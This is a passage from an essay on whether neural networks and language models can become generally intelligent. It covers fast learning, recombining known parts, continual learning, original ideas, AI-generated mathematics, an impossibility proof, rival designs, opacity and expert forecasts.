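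Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that such expectations explain most of our apparent generality. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. To learn a task quickly, a learner needs assumptions that suit that kind of task. They think people adapt quickly to what mattered for survival and poorly to much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, plays badly compared with a chess program.

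Byrnes answers this well in *Foom & Doom 1*. A person learning to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours, using an ordinary human brain that evolution can't have prepared for the task. So people must have some general way of learning quickly, even if it works better on some tasks than on others.

If training on text is a model's equivalent of evolution, we should ask how quickly the trained model learns something new. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model had seen almost no Kalamang in training, but it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than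 the explanations of grammar, which a human student would expect to learn from too.

Training on text gives a model facts, which evolution didn't give people, as well as ways of learning, which it did, so neither way of counting is quite right. An employer would mostly care whether a trained model can learn a new job from the material a new employee gets. By that standard, models are much closer to people than the word counts suggest, at least when the job resembles something in their training. They are further behind on tasks where text helps less, such as the visual puzzles on which most of them did worse than three-year-olds.

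### Recombining familiar parts

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought "systematicity" and used it to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. People who can think one thought can also think the others that rearrange its parts.
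2. A symbolic system explains this, because it builds thoughts out of parts. A rule for "X loves Y" works whoever X and Y are.
3. A network can have a unit that responds to "John loves Mary" and none that responds to "Mary loves John". Nothing about networks in general rules this out.
4. So networks don't explain systematic thought, unless they happen to implement a symbolic system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run symbolic rules, just as a computer chip does, but they argued that the rules would then explain the network's abilities. Their argument is about whether a network's design guarantees that it can recombine what it knows. Someone who only wants to build an AGI doesn't need that guarantee, as long as training reliably produces networks that can do this.

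A child who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean has no trouble with "jump twice", but for a long time neural networks didn't seem able to combine familiar words in new ways like this. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands with the actions they stand for. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on thousands of commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but left out every command that combined "jump" with anything else. On those commands, even the best network was right only 1.2% of the time.

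Five years later, the same two researchers trained a network that passed a related test. They gave it a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one, "dax" might mean a red dot and "fep" might mean doing something three times, so "dax fep" means three red dots. The words meant other things in the next puzzle, so the network could do well only by working out the meanings from a few examples and combining them. On new puzzles, it answered correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people, and its mistakes resembled theirs. The network was a standard transformer with no symbolic parts, and only its training was unusual.

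This refutes the claim that networks can't recombine familiar parts, but it doesn't show that they do so as freely as people. The network had trained on thousands of examples of one kind of recombination, and it still failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training. Language models' training is much more varied, because nearly every sentence people write is a new combination of known words. They have also become good at combining rules in puzzles such as Chollet's. Their remaining weakness is with unusual combinations. For example, Claude Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that mixed its rules in a less familiar way. That looks like a difference of degree, and more varied training has reduced it before.

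### Learning on the job

Unlike most new employees, a language model doesn't get much better at its job over the first six months, because its weights stay fixed after release. Hassabis was still listing this lack of continual learning as a shortcoming in April 2026.

Neural networks can lose old skills when they are trained on new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to small numbers, then trained it to add two. After fifteen rounds of training on the new sums, it got none of the old ones right. They called this "catastrophic interference", now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

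A unit with two weights can show how learning something new makes a network forget what it learned before. Suppose the unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and both weights are 0.5. For the inputs (1, 1) it correctly gives 1. It is then trained to give 2 for (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that answer, so training raises it to 2 and leaves the second at 0.5. The unit now gives 2.5 for (1, 1), which is wrong. Weights of 2 and −1 would give both answers correctly, and training would find them if it used both examples together. Developers therefore mix all their data and train on it in one long run. A model that learned from each conversation as it happened would be training on one example at a time, so it could forget in the same way.

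Companies also have commercial and safety reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. One set of weights can serve millions of customers, and the company can test it before release. If the model keeps changing, earlier tests may no longer apply. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users. Some users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

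Developers make up for fixed weights mainly with long context and external memory. The context is the text a model can take into account when it answers, including the conversation so far. An office worker who takes in 100 words a minute takes in 48,000 in an eight-hour day, which would fill a context of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, in about three weeks. A long context also requires a lot of computation in the standard design, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion pairs in every layer. External memory requires less computation. The model writes notes to a file, and software later finds the relevant ones and puts them back into the context.

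Notes are good for facts, such as a client's preference for short reports. They are worse for skills, which people often can't put into words. A model with good notes can look up every earlier attempt at a task, but it starts the next one with the same weights. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, had the opposite problem. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, but each day he had no memory of having done it before.

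Researchers have made progress in changing the weights safely. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues built a model with a large bank of memory slots. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained the whole model on the new facts. Meanwhile, the company behind the code editor Cursor was retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. These successes involved isolated facts and one narrow skill, which is far less than an employee must learn to do a whole job.

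Neural networks don't have to have fixed weights, so the disagreement is over how hard it will be to make them learn continually. People who expect AGI from present methods think better notes and frequent retraining may be enough. Byrnes and Sutton think a system has to learn all the time, and that one designed to learn once won't do this well.

### Original ideas

Hassabis's Einstein test is meant to show whether a system can produce an idea that isn't in its training data. At a Google event in May 2026, he said that current systems "clearly can't" derive special relativity from earlier physics, according to *The Einstein test*. The same article describes a hobbyist's attempt, in which the model produced "flashes of relativity" and then explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". A hobbyist's failure is weak evidence of what a large laboratory could do.

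Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives an argument for why language models would fail. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof, so he has seen closely what these systems can do. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

| Kind | What one knows | What one infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
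| Induction | These beans are from the bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain something surprising as abduction. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His example is general relativity, which Einstein couldn't have reached by induction because Newton's theory already fit almost all the data. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.

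Einstein couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions either, since deduction needs assumptions to start from. According to Zahavy, Einstein reached the main one by imagining what a person would feel. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a lift accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they can't imagine bodily experience. He suggests giving AI systems a simulated world in which they can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens.

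He grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions. It might also have caught the error that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann reject a nearly correct theory in 1913, which delayed them by two years.

His weakest step is to infer from how Einstein had the idea that anyone would have to have it that way. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck needed no imagined sensations in 1900, when he explained the light from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) adds that one documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can never be done. It also considers a weaker version of his claim, that the ability to have such ideas originally came from people with bodies. Even if that were true, it would pose no special problem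 for language models, because they already train on what those people wrote.

Zahavy's definition of abduction also covers things that models do all the time. A model that reads an error message and works out which line of a program caused it is inferring a cause from a known rule and a surprising result. Zahavy himself says that Chollet's grid puzzles require an "abductive leap" to the hidden rule, and models have since nearly mastered two series of them. His remaining claim, that models can't invent fundamental new concepts, is more plausible but harder to test. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) suggests using problems whose standard answer is known and provably wrong, so that a model has to depart from it.

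There is some evidence on his side. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, a network trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets would learn to predict their motions but would never arrive at Newton's laws. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated solar systems, and their network predicted orbits very well. But when they retrained it to predict the forces between bodies, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network was small, though, and its initial training covered only orbits, which Kepler had also studied without finding Newton's law.

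Balani and Panda suggest another explanation for the gap. They think a system revises its basic ideas only if being wrong has bad consequences for it, and that a model with fixed weights faces none. This connects originality with continual learning, but it is speculative. Reinforcement learning penalises mistakes during training, and it isn't obvious why the penalty has to come later.

### The mathematical results

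Mathematics is the best place to look for original ideas from AI, because people can check the results. The results do need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published but that the owner of the website listing the problems didn't know about.

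A better case came three months later, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728 that the proof-checking program Lean confirmed. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He added that earlier papers contained similar results proved by similar methods.

The largest claim so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. TNW reported that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

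A Lean proof is much better evidence than a company's claim, because Lean checks every step. But someone has to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and Lean can't check whether a proof contains a new idea or a clever combination of old ones. Human experts have to judge that, which will take a while for 722 manuscripts.

Even if all the results are correct, Zahavy can answer that proving theorems is deduction. He writes that his proposal applies to the physical sciences, but also that mathematics needs the same kind of leap, with an abstract landscape in place of the physical world. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that new mathematics arises in at least four ways, and that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning covers them all. A hard proof often needs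 a new definition or an unexpected connection between fields, and it would be strange to call that mere deduction when a person does it. The results so far are strong evidence against the idea that language models only repeat what they have read. It is not yet known whether a model can come up with an idea like the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further than any of these critics. They claim a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by learning from data.

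They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves like a person is certain to exist, and it fits into her computer. Her program doesn't even have to be good. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, the program A only has to satisfy

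Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. If 10 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, random choice is right 10% of the time, and the program has to do a little better than that. The learning method may also fail on most attempts.

The theorem says that even this is intractable, which means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. For a situation described in 100 bits, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. The proof works by contradiction:

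1. Take a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Someone has a source of paired data, x and y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on this data, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
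3. Test the resulting program on new data. If it beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. This would quickly solve a problem that nobody can solve quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human until someone tests it carefully. They argue that building human abilities separately and then combining them wouldn't help, because if it worked, it would also be a fast way to solve the intractable problem.

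*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that her method works on any data, including data that looks nothing like human behaviour. Computer scientists have long known that no method can learn everything. For example, no feasible method will learn to predict an output that is a scrambled code of the input. Human behaviour is more regular than that. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar.

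Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out learning tasks that neural networks have already learned. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" would not change the mathematics, and networks learned those labels in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some scrambled codes. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would then be part of the data, which makes learning easier, and that programs for such procedures probably exist already. He also says that a real proof would have to consider the assumptions built into a particular learning method. Convolutional networks learn to recognise photographs partly because their design suits photographs. A design that suits human behaviour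 in the same way may exist, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

His objection seems logically decisive to me. Even without it, the theorem would be of limited use to either side, because it covers every possible learning method and so would rule out LeCun's and Byrnes's systems along with language models. It is also about imitating people, and a system could do most paid work without behaving as people do, just as a chess program can beat everyone without playing like a human.

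### How the rival designs would fill the gaps

LeCun's JEPA networks turn visual input into short lists of numbers and learn to predict the next list. A robot can use such predictions to plan. It turns a picture of the present scene into a list s and a picture of the goal into a list g. It then predicts the list P(s, a) that each of many possible action sequences a would lead to, and picks the sequence with the smallest distance ‖P(s, a) − g‖. It carries out the first action, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

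Meta tested this in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Its V-JEPA 2 model learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories it had never seen, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts. This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn how the world works by watching, and then needs little practice to act in it. A system that can predict the results of actions before taking them is also close to what Zahavy wants. But prediction of this kind doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. V-JEPA 2 is a neural network, so if its design leads to AGI, that will still be a success for neural networks.

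Byrnes's proposal is harder to assess because its central part is missing. He thinks most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and constantly learns to predict what will happen next. A smaller, mostly inborn part supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity, which determine which predictions and plans are worth pursuing. Such a system would learn on the job by design, and people show that it can learn quickly and have original ideas. But the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes says that dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do. None of these theories has produced a useful program.

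One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a fairly simple way to handle it. His reply is reasonable, but because the algorithm hasn't been found, the claim that it would have the abilities neural networks are said to lack rests on his assumption that it works like a brain, which has them. The algorithm might turn out to be an artificial neural network with a new learning rule, or something that few people would call a network.

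Program search is the approach most different from today's networks. Programs consist of parts that can be recombined automatically, so a procedure for "do it twice" works on "jump" as soon as the system has a procedure for "jump". A few examples are often enough to rule out nearly all wrong programs. Learning something new also doesn't damage old knowledge, because adding a program to a library leaves the others unchanged.

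A library also shortens the search. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, searches for programs that solve a set of problems, saves the pieces that several solutions share, and trains a neural network to predict which pieces a new problem needs. If the library grows to 100 routines and a ten-step solution then takes four steps, the number of candidates falls from the 10¹⁷ of the earlier example to 100⁴, or 100 million. DreamCoder rediscovered several laws of physics this way, including Newton's second law. But the researchers had given it the quantities to consider, such as mass and acceleration, and choosing those was a large part of what Newton did. Most real problems don't come with such a list, which is why Chollet wants networks to handle perception and guide the search.

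Program search is already not clearly separate from present methods. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has a language model suggest changes to a program, runs each new version, and keeps those that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. Zahavy objects that AlphaEvolve needs a score to improve, which Einstein did not have. Still, AlphaEvolve is a working example of program search, and it consists of a language model and a fairly simple loop around it.

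## Whether opacity makes networks seem more intelligent

Some doubts about neural networks don't depend on any particular missing ability. On this view, networks look more intelligent than they are because nobody can see how they work. The argument goes like this:

1. When people can't see how something works, they judge it by its behaviour.
2. People who judge by behaviour alone tend to credit a thing with more intelligence than it has.
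3. Trained neural networks are hard to see into.
4. So people overrate the intelligence of neural networks.

The first premise is hardly controversial, since people have little else to judge by. The second needs evidence, and it is much older than deep learning.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in his paper *ELIZA* (1966) that a program can dazzle even experienced observers, but that "its magic crumbles away" once someone explains it in plain language. The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and no longer counts the program as intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped readers would react this way to ELIZA, his own program for typed conversation.

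ELIZA usually played a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence, and each keyword had templates. One template matched any sentence with "you" followed later by "me". It split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me", and a rule inserted the third piece into a stock phrase to make "What makes you think I hate you?" A similar rule could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?", whatever X meant.

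Anyone who knows the second rule can predict that the program would respond to "I am 40 years old" by asking how long the user had been 40 years old. Besides making a program less impressive, then, an explanation lets people predict what it will do in cases they haven't tried. In ELIZA's case, those predictions make it look less intelligent.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum concluded that users supplied the knowledge and insight they saw in the program. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he built it for research into conversation between people and machines and did not set out to invent a chatbot.

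A famous story about ELIZA seems to contradict Weizenbaum's remark about magic. The ELIZA Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his 1976 recollection that users quickly became emotionally involved with the program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The story is weak evidence either way, because she may have watched him write the program without learning its rules, and she may have wanted privacy without thinking the program was intelligent, as people do with a diary.

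### Braitenberg's vehicles and McDermott's names

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point in *Vehicles* (1984) with imaginary machines. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp. An onlooker might call it aggressive. If the wires don't cross, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and looks timid.

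Braitenberg called his conclusion the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Such a machine is easy to invent, but its mechanism is hard to work out from its behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his remark that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity". *How does this relate to Minds and Machines?*, a website about the vehicles, adds that an observer can hardly identify the mechanism without opening the machine.

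Braitenberg's law is about complexity, though, and an observer who guesses that a large neural network is complicated inside is right. Critics of networks need to claim instead that observers imagine the wrong mechanism. For example, an observer might think a network has learned what elephants are when it only responds to the texture of their skin. Such mistakes have certainly happened, but they don't follow from the law.

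In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers led people to overrate programs by giving parts of them flattering names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. He thought the General Problem Solver, a program by Simon, Newell and a colleague, had caused needless excitement and should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Flattering names can mislead even people who read the code, so opacity isn't to blame here.

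David Chapman, a former AI researcher, applied both complaints to deep learning in his online book *Gradient Dissent* (2023). He coined the word "backpropaganda" for misleading ways of talking about networks, including the word "neural". The name plays on backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. He thinks researchers use trial and error to find designs that work, without theoretical principles to guide them, and that the misleading talk helps them justify continuing to do so.

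### What the experiments measured

Psychologists have tested parts of the second premise, but most of them measured something close to perceived intelligence, not perceived intelligence itself.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether people attribute minds to things they can't predict. They asked 32 people to read about 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock called Clocky. Half read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on the owner when the snooze button was pressed. The others read that it would do one or the other, with no way of knowing which. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on having a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

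The reported effect size was 1.03, which normally counts as large. But the difference was only 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of the standard deviation between participants, and both averages were near the bottom of the scale. People also thought the unpredictable gadgets were less efficient.

In another of their experiments, 55 museum visitors each asked a computerised robot ten yes-or-no questions, which it answered at random. Visitors who got five yeses and five noes attributed more of a mind to the robot than those who got eight answers of one kind (r = 0.34), but it did not seem more efficient to them. In a third experiment, 63 people watched videos of a robot. Those who had to predict its next action, for a dollar per correct guess, attributed more of a mind to it than the others did (d = 0.56).

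Waytz and colleagues think people treat a machine as a person because doing so helps them feel they understand it. Haslam (2023) similarly describes this as a substitute for understanding how an opaque tool works. A lock seems stubborn when the key sticks, but may not seem to have a mind otherwise. Likewise, the 49 students in one of Waytz's surveys were more likely to say their computer had a mind of its own if it often malfunctioned (r = 0.52), though presumably none of them thought the malfunctions made it more intelligent.

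Unpredictability is also different from opacity. Most people don't know how a pocket calculator works, but they know what it will do. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) came closer to testing opacity by measuring what people know about AI. In one of its studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI, then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and judged whether AI could do seven tasks, including composing a song and driving a car.

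People who knew less about AI found it more magical but less capable. The reported statistics imply that knowledge had a correlation of about −0.21 with seeing AI as magical and 0.15 with seeing it as capable. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, suggests that advertising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it. That may be true, although the less knowledgeable people in this study rated its capability lower. The study is correlational, and it tested general knowledge of AI, which wouldn't let even someone with a perfect score explain how a particular network reaches its answers.

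In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) varied how much people could see of a robot's workings and asked them directly about its intelligence. The small robot drove around a pen looking for people. It had six simple routines, including roaming, avoiding obstacles and shutting down temporarily to save its battery. Of the 45 people who watched a video of it, about half also saw a display of which routine was active.

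The display raised their average score for understanding the robot from 1.86 to 3.39 out of 6, a large effect (d of about 0.85), but it hardly changed their ratings of the robot's intelligence. A second experiment, with 55 adults who watched the robot in person, produced the same results. *Using Other Minds*, a thesis from the same research, also found that the display improved understanding in a larger, more international sample.

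The display also raised the share of video viewers who thought the robot was thinking, from 36% to 65%, whereas Weizenbaum's remark implies that it should have fallen. McDermott's complaint may explain the rise, because the labels on the display included "Sleep" and "Detect Human". "Detect Human" was the name of a routine that relied on a heat sensor, which an animal would also have set off.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Mind, thinking or magic | Intelligence or something near it |
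|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues, gadgets | 32 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.02 or 1.69 out of 7 | Efficiency: 3.34 or 4.11 out of 7 |
| Waytz and colleagues, robot's answers | 55 | Evenly mixed, mostly yes or mostly no | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26 out of 5 | Efficiency: 2.89, 3.29 or 2.84 out of 5 |
| Tully and colleagues | 1,000 | Five fewer right answers out of 17 | About 0.65 points more magical on a seven-point scale | About 0.35 points less capable on a seven-point scale |
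| Wortham and colleagues, video | 45 | Workings hidden or shown | 36% or 65% said it was thinking | Intelligence: 2.64 or 2.74 out of 5 |

Only the robot experiments by Wortham and colleagues had people rate intelligence itself, and they were small. The video experiment had too few participants to rule out that the display lowered the ratings by half a point or raised them by 0.7. Many people who watched the robot believed that its goals and abilities were far more complex than they were, as Braitenberg would have expected, but they didn't rate its intelligence highly.

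None of these experiments involved conversation with a language model, where people might be easier to impress. In a study closer to that situation, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed people how a model or a person had done on one question and asked them to predict how the same model or person would do on another. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would have trusted them with, because people expected success to carry over as it does between human skills. This is the best evidence here that people overrate language models. But the researchers did not vary how much people knew about how the models worked, so the study doesn't show that opacity is the cause.

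### How opaque networks are

AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, has about 60 million weights. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* quotes the computer scientist Jason Yosinski, who said that understanding the network would take "some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Reading them nonstop at one a second would take almost two years, and reading the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's model at the same rate would take about 21,000 years.

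Anyone who has a neural network's weights can repeat every multiplication that led to an answer. The network is opaque in the way a tax code is, where anyone can look up each rule but nobody can hold them all in mind at once. Much of the difficulty of understanding a network comes from what it has learned. People can't give a short definition of "chair" that covers beanbags and excludes low tables, so it would be surprising if a network's version of the concept were short.

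Networks can therefore be understood in principle. But the argument from opacity depends only on their being hard to understand in practice, and they still are, though researchers have begun to identify some of the computations inside them. The best-known models are even harder for outsiders to study, because companies such as OpenAI keep the weights secret.

Nautilus describes a case in which opacity could have hidden a serious flaw. A medical team in Pittsburgh trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, so that the hospital could send low-risk patients home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that sent patients with asthma home. These patients rarely had complications in the hospital's records because the hospital had always put them in intensive care. The researchers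 assumed that the networks had learned the same rule, which nobody could have discovered by reading the weights. The networks' accuracy had made them seem more medically competent than they were.

Tests can sometimes reveal a network's flaws without anyone reading its weights. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech asked a network whether the windows in pictures had drapes and recorded which part of each picture it used. The network started at the bottom and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training data were often in bedrooms. Opacity is thus mainly a danger when the tests resemble the training data, as the patient records did, because better tests can expose such flaws.

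Opacity can also make people trust a network less. Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company a choice between an accurate network and a less accurate program with simple rules. The company chose the rules because it could understand them. But trust isn't the same as perceived intelligence, since a client may think an adviser is brilliant and still want to hear the reasons.

### Brains, explanations and hidden ability

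Human brains are opaque too. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, without knowing what any neuron is doing, and nobody concludes that human intelligence is an illusion. So opacity alone is no reason to think that a network is less intelligent than it looks. A critic can reply that we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Someone who can explain a legal contract can nearly always count the blocks in a picture, but that isn't true of language models. This is a good reason to be careful with networks because they are unfamiliar, and it would apply just as much to a transparent machine with an unusual mix of abilities.

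A mechanism can be intelligent even if we understand how it works. Otherwise, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill. A visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine could perceive. But a visitor inside an enlarged brain would find only cells and chemicals, even though people do perceive.

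So it matters what the explanation reveals. ELIZA's rules ignored the meaning of nearly every word, so learning them gives people good reason to expect bad answers. AlphaGo Zero's training loop takes only four steps to explain, but the explanation makes the program's strength at Go easier to believe. People who lower their opinion in both cases aren't responding to what they have learned, and that habit is part of what the critics' opponents call the AI effect. Weizenbaum (1967) took a similar view in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, a year after his paper on ELIZA, arguing that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of a conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike.

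Finally, opacity can hide an ability as well as the lack of one. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems for a version of GPT-3. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights. Anyone judging the model by its first answers would have underrated it, and nobody could have found the ability by looking at the numbers inside. More recently, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose when models could keep their earlier reasoning.

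An example from engineering suggests that an opaque system can seem either less or more capable than it is. In 1996, Nautilus recounts, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had a program develop an electronic circuit by trial and error. The circuit told two tones apart almost perfectly, though some of the parts it needed weren't connected to the rest. Those parts worked through slight electromagnetic interference with their neighbours, so an engineer looking at the wiring diagram would have said they did nothing. But the circuit failed when Thompson copied it to other components or changed the temperature. Its near-perfect score had therefore made it look more reliable than it was.

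The argument from opacity is therefore a good reason to be less certain about a network's abilities, but not to lower one's estimate of them. Lowering the estimate requires evidence about the network itself, such as KataGo's failure to defend a surrounded ring of stones.

### Whether weak theory makes forecasts worthless

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, argues that experts' forecasts of AGI deserve less weight because experts don't know why deep learning works so well. Most experts expect AGI this century, which the post describes as a main reason to expect it. But they choose designs largely by experiment, and they have nothing like the precise theory that physicists have for electrons. Some results even seem to contradict older ideas about machine learning, which predict that a model with far more weights than training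 examples will "overfit", meaning that it memorises the examples and does badly on new ones. Large networks often do well on both. The post concludes that experts mostly judge the future from the pace of recent progress, as a layperson might.

This argument could hold even if networks are as intelligent as they look. Its author thought AGI probably would not arrive within 50 years, but admitted that the reasons for this view were weak.

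One commenter objected, citing a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, anyone who would count a failure against networks has to count a success in their favour. Likewise, anyone who trusts experts less because they lack a theory would have to trust them more if they had one. But the experts of 50 years earlier understood their hand-written programs very well, and trusting their predictions of when AGI would arrive would have been a mistake.

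The example shows that understanding one's own programs isn't enough to forecast well. But those experts had no theory of general intelligence, or of how far their programs were from it. Such a theory would probably improve forecasts, and today's experts lack one too. So the objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

The commenters also gave a better reason for distrusting expert forecasts: experts give different answers to nearly the same question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

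People can sometimes make good predictions without a theory. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But a forecast of AGI also depends on predicting whether a model with a given loss could run a company. The argument from weak theory is strongest at this step, because nobody has a tested rule for it.

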